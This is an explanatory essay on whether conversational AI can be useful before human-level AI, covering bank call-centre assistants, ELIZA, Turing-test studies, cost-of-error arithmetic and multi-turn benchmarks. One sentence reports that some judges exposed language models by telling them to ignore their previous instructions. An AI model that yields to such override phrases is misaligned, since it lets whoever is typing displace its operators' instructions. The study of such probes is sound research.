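# Useful conversational AI before human-level AI, and what it does to jobs

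## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Conversational AI is software that people use by talking or writing to it in ordinary language. Companies offer it for customer service, emotional support, advice on money or health, and finding and summarising scientific papers. Some people argue that this software can be useful for such work long before AI matches human intelligence in general, and that it can already transform many jobs. Some critics think that an open-ended conversation can draw on anything a person knows, so a machine able to hold one would already be about as intelligent as a person. Others accept that the software works but doubt that it changes employment much.

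Since July 2026, a voice robot has answered customers' calls to the bank SEB in Lithuania at night, at weekends and on public holidays. Customers describe the problem in their own words instead of choosing from a numbered menu, and the robot can block a payment card, access to internet banking, or both. According to Lrytas' *Viename bankų* (2026), which carries the bank's announcement, SEB meant the robot for clearly defined, standard situations where speed matters most; anyone who needs more help can still speak to an employee. On the first night customers blocked cards and accounts, and none asked for a person. The bank thought it was too early to conclude much from that, and it did not give the number of calls.

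The machine on this line needs only enough intelligence to turn speech into text, tell a lost card from a declined one, find out which card the caller means, block it and confirm the block. An employee who did only this all night would use very little of what they know. Related tasks are harder, though not always because they need more intelligence. Replacing the card can involve several systems and teams (PYMNTS, *25% of Card Replacement Calls Point to an AI Opportunity*, 2026). Lifting a block requires being sure who is calling. Pape (2026), in *Fiserv call center reactivated stolen cards, lawsuit alleges*, reported that FiCare Federal Credit Union accuses the payments company Fiserv of letting callers with stolen data through its checks and lifting fraud blocks for them; five others reported the same. A more intelligent person or machine might have done no better, since a thief with all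 the right answers sounds just like the customer. Lifting a block by mistake is also more serious than blocking a card by mistake, because it may leave the account empty. SEB's robot can make only the second mistake, which gives the customer an awkward day.

### Possibility, timing and jobs

The argument conflates three claims that need different evidence, so two people can easily disagree about it while each has a different claim in mind.

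The most modest claim is that a machine can talk usefully with people without being human-level AI. One example would establish this, if people could rely on the system in conversation for some real purpose and it failed at other mental work most adults can do. SEB's robot is such an example for a very small purpose. A critic can fairly reply that blocking cards is hardly conversation, and that the claim becomes interesting only for a system that gives advice or support and whose users may raise any subject. The claim would be weaker if conversational systems kept failing wherever a problem involved wider knowledge of the world, and developers could fix this only by making them better at everything.

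The timing claim is that useful conversational machines will arrive well before human-level AI. Testing it requires a date for each, and the date for human-level AI depends on a definition that nobody has settled. The gap also has to be long enough to matter, since a lead of three months would count as "before" but leave employers, workers and legislators no time to act on it. If the timing claim is true, such machines must be possible, but showing that they are possible doesn't establish the timing claim. A useful narrow machine might be possible in principle but take so much work to build, one trade at a time, that a general one arrived first.

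Evidence for the claim about jobs comes from changes in hiring, pay, headcount and what workers do each day, preferably compared with similar workers whom the technology has not reached. Impressive demonstrations and large numbers of users are not evidence for it. AI's ability at a task is also not enough to predict employment, as translation shows. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, notes that AI came close to human parity in translation nearly a decade ago, while the number of human translators has stayed more or less stable. One occupation proves little about the rest, and a steady headcount can hide changes in pay or in the work itself.

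### Narrow, general and human-level

Narrow AI is competent at only a limited range of tasks, however well it does them. A chess program that beats every human player is still narrow. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Surveys of AI researchers have asked about a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The cost condition matters because a machine could equal a human adviser and still be too expensive to replace one.

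"Human-level" is hard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no canonical set of tasks for comparing AI with humans and no agreed way to combine abilities, and that human competence itself reflects the environments people live in. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also criticizes definitions based on performance, because whoever makes the claim picks the tasks and can add or remove some afterwards. One response is to set the standard in advance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its standard from the psychology of human abilities, dividing general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning, on which researchers can then test an AI system.

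Narayanan sorts definitions of human-level AI into two groups. Some require AI to be humanlike across a range of cognitive dimensions, and others require it to be able to perform a range of economically valuable tasks. A system might meet the economic test years before the psychological one. The choice of definition matters little for the possibility claim, since a card-blocking robot falls short of human level under any of them, but the timing claim depends heavily on it.

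### Assistants, tasks and jobs

An assistant is a system that people talk or write to in ordinary language to get something done. It may make phone calls or answer them. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes Grok Bot, which calls businesses for paying subscribers, negotiates their bills and books their appointments. The subscriber is legally responsible for the call.

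A task is one piece of work, such as blocking a bank card. A job is the set of tasks, duties and responsibility that one person holds. An employee who blocks cards may also have to calm a customer who has lost their savings to a fraudster, and answers to a manager for how that conversation goes.

Automation means that a machine does a task, while augmentation means that it helps a person do the task. SEB automated card-blocking at night. Bank of America chose augmentation with EricaAssist, a tool that more than 18,000 of its customer service staff use during calls. It summarises why the client is calling, gathers relevant information and suggests next steps, and the latest version aims to do so in under three seconds. *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the employee remains responsible for the outcome, and that the bank credits the tool with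 cutting the average call by nearly a minute. Whether a bank automates or augments does not by itself determine what happens to employment. If calls get shorter and the number of calls does not rise, the bank needs fewer hours of staff time, even though the tool has not taken over any calls.

### How a present-day assistant works

Most current assistants are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give the model the start of a passage. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If it gave probability p to the token that did follow, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the error slightly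 smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting how a letter to a bank continues requires some knowledge of what people want from banks. Recipes, court judgments and quarrels require other knowledge, and the model's breadth comes from having to predict all of them. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

At this stage the model continues text and does not dependably help anyone. Given a customer's question, it may produce three more customers' questions, because web pages often list questions together. Developers therefore train it on example conversations with good replies, so that it follows instructions. They also train it on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model learns from these choices to give every reply a score. In the usual formula,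 the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that about 88% of choices go to A. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then shifts the assistant towards replies that score highly. The weakness is plain enough: people can prefer a reply that is pleasant and wrong. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can reward correctness directly.

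None of this training teaches the model a particular bank's fee for a new card or how many cards the caller has. Retrieval supplies the fee by finding relevant documents and giving them to the model to base its answer on. The assistant needs tools to look up the caller's own cards or act on them. A tool is a function in another program, which the model uses by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance to list a customer's cards or block one. Ordinary software reads the request, checks whether the rules allow it, carries it out if they do, and returns the result to the model as text. Much of what makes such an assistant safe to put on a telephone line is therefore outside the model; for example, a bank can leave out the tool that unblocks cards.

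The same model can serve a bank, a school and a law firm, with different instructions, documents and tools for each. Each role is narrow, but it is much less clear that the model is. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system with a single function, and reports that most experts, though not all, consider ChatGPT narrow. Yet ChatGPT plainly has more than one function. Generality may be better treated as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier split of AI systems into narrow and general, and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

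### From the laboratory to the payroll

AI's capabilities in the laboratory, its use by firms and its effect on employment are separate matters, and the later ones can lag far behind the first. Narayanan divides the path into four stages: models gain a capability, companies build products on it, early adopters find out what the products are good for, and organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades, citing the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric generator were disappointed. It took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever in the building it was needed, so the whole layout could follow the assembly line. One can accept these stages but doubt the pace, which rests on analogy with older technologies. Narayanan makes an exception for a sudden break with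 the past, such as AI that improves itself.

Reliability accounts for part of the gap between how an assistant performs in tests and how useful it is on a real telephone line. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 70% of test calls. It may handle seven in ten kinds of call correctly every time, in which case a bank can give it those and keep its staff for the rest. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any call, in which case the bank can't safely give it any of them. Narayanan, who draws this distinction for AI agents generally, says that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at separates the two cases. His team also tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability, measured separately, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A bank that begins with two standard requests, as SEB did, is assuming it can tell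 in advance which calls its assistant will get right.

By December 2026, OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Agents, which carry out long chains of steps by themselves, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly gaining the capabilities that matter for AI research and development, and that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models lag behind on work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated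 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

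## Does useful conversation require general intelligence?

SEB's robot needs very little intelligence because people call it about little besides lost cards. But in ordinary conversation, people change the subject, leave things half said and expect the listener to fill in the rest. Many AI researchers used to think a machine would need something like a whole human mind to handle this. If they were right, most useful talking machines would be impossible without human-level AI.

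### From conversation to a general mind

According to the argument that conversation requires general intelligence, any subject can come up in talk, and understanding what people say about it takes common sense about the world as well as knowledge of the language. Common sense has no natural boundary, so nobody can supply only the part a conversation will need. On this view, a machine that converses as people do must have a general mind.

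The mathematician Alan Turing was drawn to conversation as a test because it can cover any topic. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides the voice and the body but leaves every topic open, and Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. People still disagree about whether language models pass. Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might lose the game because it thought in a way quite unlike a person's.

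The best-known example of the need for common sense comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation. In the example, a boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, had suggested that enough of the surrounding text would settle what any word meant. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for an intelligent reader, who already has the missing knowledge.

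Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why they could not simply give the machine that knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same situations. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) was quite certain that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, would never approach the quality of a qualified human's.

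In the 1980s Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" as an informal name for problems like this, by analogy with "NP-complete". In the theory of computation, NP-complete problems are the hardest in a large class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for the whole class. An AI-complete problem would be one that nobody could solve without human-level AI. Candidates have included computer vision, driving, translation and choosing between the senses of a word, as with "pen". The analogy is loose, because mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert other problems into it. Nobody has done this for translation or driving, which have no agreed formal definition.

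Of all tasks, conversation comes closest to including the others, because people can ask about anything. Turing's interrogator, for example, described a chess position and asked for a move. A machine that always answered as well as a person could therefore do any mental work that people can put into words. But this is true only if the machine has to answer every question, and a bank's chatbot can turn down requests that have nothing to do with banking, such as a game of chess.

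*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, later proposed a test of common sense that uses pairs of sentences differing in only a word or two. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" are the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Another pair, in *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, concerns a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, or too small. The same page notes that the choice would matter to anyone translating the first example into French, which has a masculine and a feminine "they". Levesque and colleagues wanted sentences that people would find obvious but that a program could not easily settle from statistics about which words occur together.

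In the comments on the forum post *Tools want to become agents*, one person guessed that passing for human before a panel of trained judges was probably harder than developing molecular nanotechnology. The commenter thought a general intelligence should manage it eventually, but that it would be suspicious if this came before the milestones people really cared about. Another replied that a general intelligence must by definition be able to chat, since chatting is something people can do.

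Passing for human is an odd goal for a useful machine. In Turing's sample answers, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. That error might help a machine pass for a person, but it would be a fault in a bank's assistant.

Language models now easily resolve the ambiguities in the pen, councilmen and trophy sentences. Some of this may be memorization, since the sentences have been on the web for years, but the models also routinely resolve new ambiguities of the same kind. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs to know about the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen". The models picked up much of that knowledge while learning to predict text, so nobody had to compile it in an encyclopaedia for them.

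A defender of the original argument can reply that these models learned to converse by becoming fairly general, much as the argument predicted. This reply has some merit, since a machine that could talk sensibly about everything but do nothing else seems unlikely. But the models became useful to talk to while they were still much worse than skilled people at other work, such as designing the tests of AI that METR asked for.

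### A program with fifty keywords

Long before language models, some people mistook a much simpler program for a human in conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scanned each typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for taking the sentence apart and rules for putting the pieces back together. The largest set of keywords anyone had tried held about fifty.

Suppose a user typed "It seems that you hate me". One template, (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule was (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which 3 stands for the third piece, so the program printed "What makes you think I hate you". The program did not use the meaning of "hate", so it would have handled a made-up verb the same way.

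A few refinements made the program's replies more lifelike. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two keywords, "I" and "everybody". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use such words usually have someone particular in mind, so the program could ask who. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In the published conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program went back to her earlier remark because "Bullies" was not a keyword, though the reply looks like an insight.

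Weizenbaum had his program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. The user supplies most of what makes the conversation coherent. It was very hard to convince some users that they were not talking to a person.

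The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby hoped that such programs might help patients. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, he had been on the staff of a big state hospital whose psychiatric patients seldom got more than one session with a therapist a month. Colby, Watt and Gilbert described a program for treating patients in *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966). They predicted that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, in a passage quoted by eMHIC, an international digital mental health group. They did not expect it to replace the human therapist, who would help design and run it.

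Weizenbaum was appalled, and later wrote that he had not realised a short time with a fairly simple program could bring on "powerful delusional thinking", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* reports that he also objected on moral grounds, calling the idea of a computer as judge, therapist or teacher "a monstrous obscenity". Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews on his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, note that he was attacking certain uses of AI, not its possibility. Better software would not answer his moral objection, and it could worsen the delusion he worried about by making the illusion more convincing.

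Colby and Weizenbaum were arguing with little evidence about patients, and nobody tested ELIZA in a clinic. Its success shows that people will talk to a very simple program and value the experience, but not that talking to it helps them. Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what someone said, and ELIZA discarded most of what users said. He had designed it to hide its lack of understanding, but he thought a useful successor would have to reveal where it had misunderstood so that the user could correct it.

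### A table with every answer

ELIZA seldom fooled people for long if they set out to test it. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would survive such testing and still have no intelligence. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block supposed that a huge team lists them all, keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far.

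Such a machine could reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He concludes that sensible conversation is not enough to show intelligence, and that how the machine produces its replies also matters.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that Block's table-lookup machine is obviously stupid. Someone might one day write a program that models a human mind and then automatically convert it into a table, so nobody would have to think of the replies in advance. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott argues, we can't just assume that the table is not. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

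The size of the table matters more than this dispute to anyone who wants to build an assistant. If people had only 1,000 things they might say at each turn, there would be 10^90 possible conversations after 30 turns, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A real machine has to work out its replies from something much more compact, such as a general idea of how big boxes and pens are. Block's example shows that sensible talk does not logically require intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that a machine small enough to build could talk about everything without intelligence.

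### What useful conversation leaves out

Useful assistants do not have to talk about everything. Bar-Hillel was pessimistic about fully automated translation, but he urged his colleagues to stop waiting for it. He thought partly automated translation could already save translators a lot of time, and a section heading in his longer report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), describes commercial translation of this kind as attainable in the near future. People who expect useful conversation to arrive before general intelligence similarly argue that a machine can do a lot while knowing less than a person, provided that someone arranges the work to suit it.

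One way to do this is to limit the subject. A word with several meanings usually has only one of them in a chemistry paper, so a chemistry glossary removes much of the ambiguity without any understanding of chemistry. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes the future Eric Drexler has imagined, full of such specialised services, each superhuman at its own task. But Bar-Hillel thought the glossary's success was also a danger, because on the rare occasion when a word means something else, the machine will still print the usual translation, and the sentence will make sense but be wrong.

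A company can also limit the topics its assistant discusses more easily than the topics its customers raise. For example, a woman reporting a stolen card might mention that her husband took it. Blocking the card and posting a new one to the caller's home is right for nearly everyone else, but in her case the husband may take the new card too. Someone with ordinary common sense would notice this risk, even though the bank's instructions for lost cards don't cover it.

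Most callers have more ordinary problems, and the same ones keep coming up. Suppose that customers call with 200 kinds of problem, and that the second most common comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Then 62 kinds account for 80% of the calls. A company can save a great deal of work by automating only those 62, without solving the general problem.

Bar-Hillel argued that the last 20% of the job takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent may stay out of reach. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that the job is four-fifths done once a program handles 80% of it. He was thinking of programs that people built rule by rule. A language model has a better chance with a rare request, because it may have learned from something similar, but the company will find it hard to check how reliably the model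 handles such requests. In the example above, none of the rarest 100 kinds of problem comes up more than about once in 590 calls. To be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than 1% of calls about one of these problems, the company would need to see it handle about 300 such calls in a row without a failure. Collecting those from real customers would take nearly 180,000 calls. The company can invent test cases instead, but only for problems that it has thought of.

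A language model can attempt rare requests because it has learned from records of human conversation. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, suggests that many features of intelligence are already embedded in the texts people have written, so a program can reproduce those features without going through the mental processes that produced them. On this view, a model can comfort a worried customer because it has learned from many examples of people comforting one another.

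The records have a weakness because people do not write things down in proportion to how true they are. Rapaport quotes the example that the phrase "pigs fly" may well appear more often than "pigs walk". Training a model by rewarding right answers helps less with advice, because a computer often cannot check whether advice is right. The records may also omit what experienced staff know but have never needed to write down.

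Handover makes the remaining gaps less serious. The assistant deals with what it can and passes the rest to an employee, much as Bar-Hillel's translation machine would have relied on a human editor. Handover helps only when the assistant recognises that it can't handle a case, which is why Weizenbaum wanted a program that would reveal its misunderstandings. If the assistant treats the call from the woman with the stolen card as routine and posts the new card, handover does nothing for her. The critics are also still partly right, because a company that relies on handover still needs someone with general intelligence, though less often.

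Sometimes the user can check the output. A tenant who asks for a polite letter to a landlord can judge whether the draft is polite, and even a mediocre draft may save an hour. A tenant who asks whether the landlord's notice is legally valid usually can't judge the reply, because people tend to ask such questions when they don't know the answer, and a wrong reply in good English looks just like a right one. Bar-Hillel made the same point about the chemistry paper, where even a professional editor could not correct a wrong translation that read well. Laypeople are probably easier to mislead. Rapaport thinks they generally take fluent language at face value, and Weizenbaum warned in 1966 that a program that gave the illusion of understanding might also seem to have judgement people could trust.

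### What an unseen mistake costs

All this affects whether an assistant is worth using, and a simple formula shows how. Let a be the cost of the machine for each contact with a customer, e the share of contacts that it hands over, and h the cost of having an employee deal with one. Let w be the share of contacts in which the machine makes a mistake that nobody notices at the time, and L the average loss from such a mistake. The expected cost of a contact is then

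a + e·h + w·L.

Take some made-up but reasonable figures. The machine costs $0.50 a contact, it hands over 35% of them, an employee costs $6 and the machine makes an unnoticed mistake in 5%. Without the mistakes, each contact would cost $0.50 + 0.35 × $6 = $2.60, which is less than half the price of an employee. If a mistake costs $20 on average, the total rises to $3.60, and the machine is still much cheaper. At $100 the total is $7.60, and the company would do better to leave the telephone to its staff. The two options cost the same when

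L = (h(1 − e) − a) / w = $3.40 / 0.05 = $68.

A conversational AI might pay for itself answering questions about parcels but lose money answering questions about pensions, even if it made mistakes equally often on both.

By the same formula, halving the share of unnoticed mistakes doubles the break-even loss to $136, while cutting handovers from 35% to 15% raises it only to $92. Handing over more contacts can even save money. Suppose a more cautious setting passes on half of all contacts and reduces unnoticed mistakes from 5% to 1%. The cost becomes $3.50 + 0.01 × L. That is ten cents more than before when a mistake costs $20, but when a mistake costs $100, the total falls from $7.60 to $4.50. A high handover rate may therefore be a sensible choice for a company whose mistakes are expensive, rather than a sign of a poor system.

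The comparison so far has unfairly ignored employees' mistakes. If employees made unnoticed mistakes in 3% of the contacts they handled, at the same average loss per mistake, the break-even point would rise from $68 to about $111. At 8%, the machine would be cheaper whatever the average loss. The usual complaint that an assistant is unreliable means little until someone has measured the staff's error rate in the same way.

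The average loss is the hardest number to estimate. If 99 mistakes in 100 cost $5 each and the other one costs $10,000, the average is almost $105, well above break-even. But if 5% of contacts contain an unnoticed mistake, the expensive one occurs only once in 2,000 contacts, and a trial of 500 calls would most likely miss it. The company would then put the average loss at $5 and the cost of a contact at $2.85, when a contact actually costs about $7.85. With emotional support, the rare mistake may lead to a death, and it is unclear whether the formula should put a dollar figure on that.

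Who pays for mistakes also matters. Suppose the average mistake costs $100, of which the company bears $20 and the customer $80. The assistant then costs the company $3.60 per contact, which saves it money, but the total cost to the company and its customers is $7.60. The company could truthfully report a saving while leaving its customers worse off by more than it saved.

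## How well do current systems hold a conversation?

How often an assistant makes mistakes that nobody notices depends partly on how well it can hold a conversation. That takes at least four abilities: sounding natural, keeping track of what people want as the conversation goes on, speaking without long silences or interruptions, and finishing the task. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice systems on simulated telephone calls and errands. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring distractions and took turns respectably, but it completed only about 1% of its tasks. It ignored distractions so well partly because it hardly ever acted at all.

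### Sounding human

Language models have made the most progress at sounding human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's game with 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In each five-minute game, a judge chatted with a person and a machine, then chose which one was human. A judge guessing at random would choose the machine half the time. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. They chose Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B in 56%, and ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, in 23%.

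Both language models had instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMA 38%. GPT-4o, at the time the usual model in ChatGPT, also played without it and won 21%, no better than ELIZA. A few lines of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it more capable, so the score is a poor measure of how useful a model is. Even without the persona, though, GPT-4.5 would have met Turing's prediction that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, since they were right only 64% of the time.

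The judges were not very demanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the median game had eight messages. The reason they gave most often for their choices was style, such as a typing error. The most accurate judges said something bizarre or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions, but few judges tried either. Ignorance was another good clue that the other side was human, because a model imitating a person has to avoid showing knowledge that most people lack.

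Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and in 37 games at a New Zealand university, only one judge mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suspect that the five-minute limit explains earlier successes, but GPT-4-Turbo is also older than GPT-4.5, so the difference could come from the time limit or the model. A 15-minute version of Jones and Bergen's test is more informative. Judges took GPT-5 with a persona for the human in 59% of its games and LLaMA in 56%. LLaMA had won 65% of the five-minute games against judges from the same website, so the extra time probably helped the judges a little, but they still did worse than chance.

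People may fail to spot a machine because it writes like a person or because they overlook the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Beyond pass or fail*. More than 3,800 people read short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, each with two written answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. On a scale where zero is guessing, their ability to pick out the human's answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. But a simple statistical model using only features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 was also a much better judge than the people were. The differences had therefore shrunk but not disappeared, and most readers missed them. A judge who could ask follow-up questions might have done better.

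A bank's assistant that loses track of which of two cards a customer asked it to block does the customer much more harm than one that only sounds like a machine.

### Keeping track over many turns

Developers usually test models on complete instructions, but people often explain what they want a bit at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this matters by splitting complete instructions across several turns. One example is a school arithmetic problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then mentions the snowball fight, the 20 an hour, the 60 and the melting, one at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will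 say three hours, and will then have to abandon that answer.

Researchers reworded 600 instructions as sets of smaller pieces and tested how well 15 models followed them when the pieces arrived over several turns. The tests used more than 200,000 simulated conversations and covered six kinds of task, including writing programs, querying databases and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average score fell by 39%. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they scored 95% of what they had scored on the original wording, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The rest comes from spreading the instruction over several turns.

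A lower average can mean that a model has become less able or more erratic. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, which is close to the model's best, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart on a scale of 100. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did it in a given run was largely luck. Making their word choice less random helped much less than it did with complete instructions.

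The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them. They also wrote long replies, which added more of their own guesses to the conversation, and gave too little weight to what the user had said in the middle. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93% with complete instructions and 59% when the instructions came in pieces. The score rose to 65% if the user repeated everything so far at every turn, and to 77% if the user instead summed up once at the end. A real customer is unlikely to do either, and may not know which turn will be the last.

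The simulated user in these tests also makes the task harder, because it adds the next piece of information but seldom objects when the model has assumed something wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think this leads to the trouble, which they describe as a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Developers train models to be helpful to an average person, so a model can reasonably guess and offer a provisional answer. If the user then adds a detail without objecting, the model treats this as approval. In their version of the test, GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, so a more capable model did not solve the problem.

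Liu and colleagues added a second model that reads the conversation so far and rewrites it as one complete request, following a few rules drawn from earlier failures. With this help, GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6%. Rewriting also raised the score of a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a system that stored facts about the user and looked them up raised it only to 56.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that scaling up cannot help, because the conversation lacks information that even a bigger model could not supply. This seems too strong, because the simulated user has revealed every piece of information by the last turn. One of their rules is to collect all the numbers the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies, which suggests that the information was there but mixed up with the assistant's guesses.

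Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling other programs and fell by 13 on writing code, perhaps because the model can build on an early draft of a program. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, removing the replies corrected 51% of the failures but made 15% of the correct answers wrong. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by deleting what the assistant said. The same experiment suggests some progress, since giving instructions in pieces lowered the older GPT-4o's score by 19 points and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna's by 14.

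Customers also change their minds. Someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, decide on Brooklyn instead, and then ask to book a table. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built seven-turn conversations in which the user added a detail twice, revised one twice and switched to a related task twice. Models also received each final request on its own, so their scores with and without the preceding conversation can be compared.

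| Task | GPT-5.5, single request | GPT-5.5, changing requests | GPT-5.1, single request | GPT-5.1, changing requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99% | 80.5% | 98% | 82% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% | 72% | 66% |
| Web research | 65% | 57% | 49% | 34% |
| Software repair | 86% | 80% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 scored zero on software repair because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 lost only three points when the user added details and two when the user revised them, but more than eleven when the user switched tasks. Its result with added details is much better than GPT-5.2's in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but the user here added only two details, and splitting the instruction into more pieces might have lowered the score more. Restating the user's current wishes at every turn helped here too. When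 the user switched tasks in the database query tests, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored on single requests.

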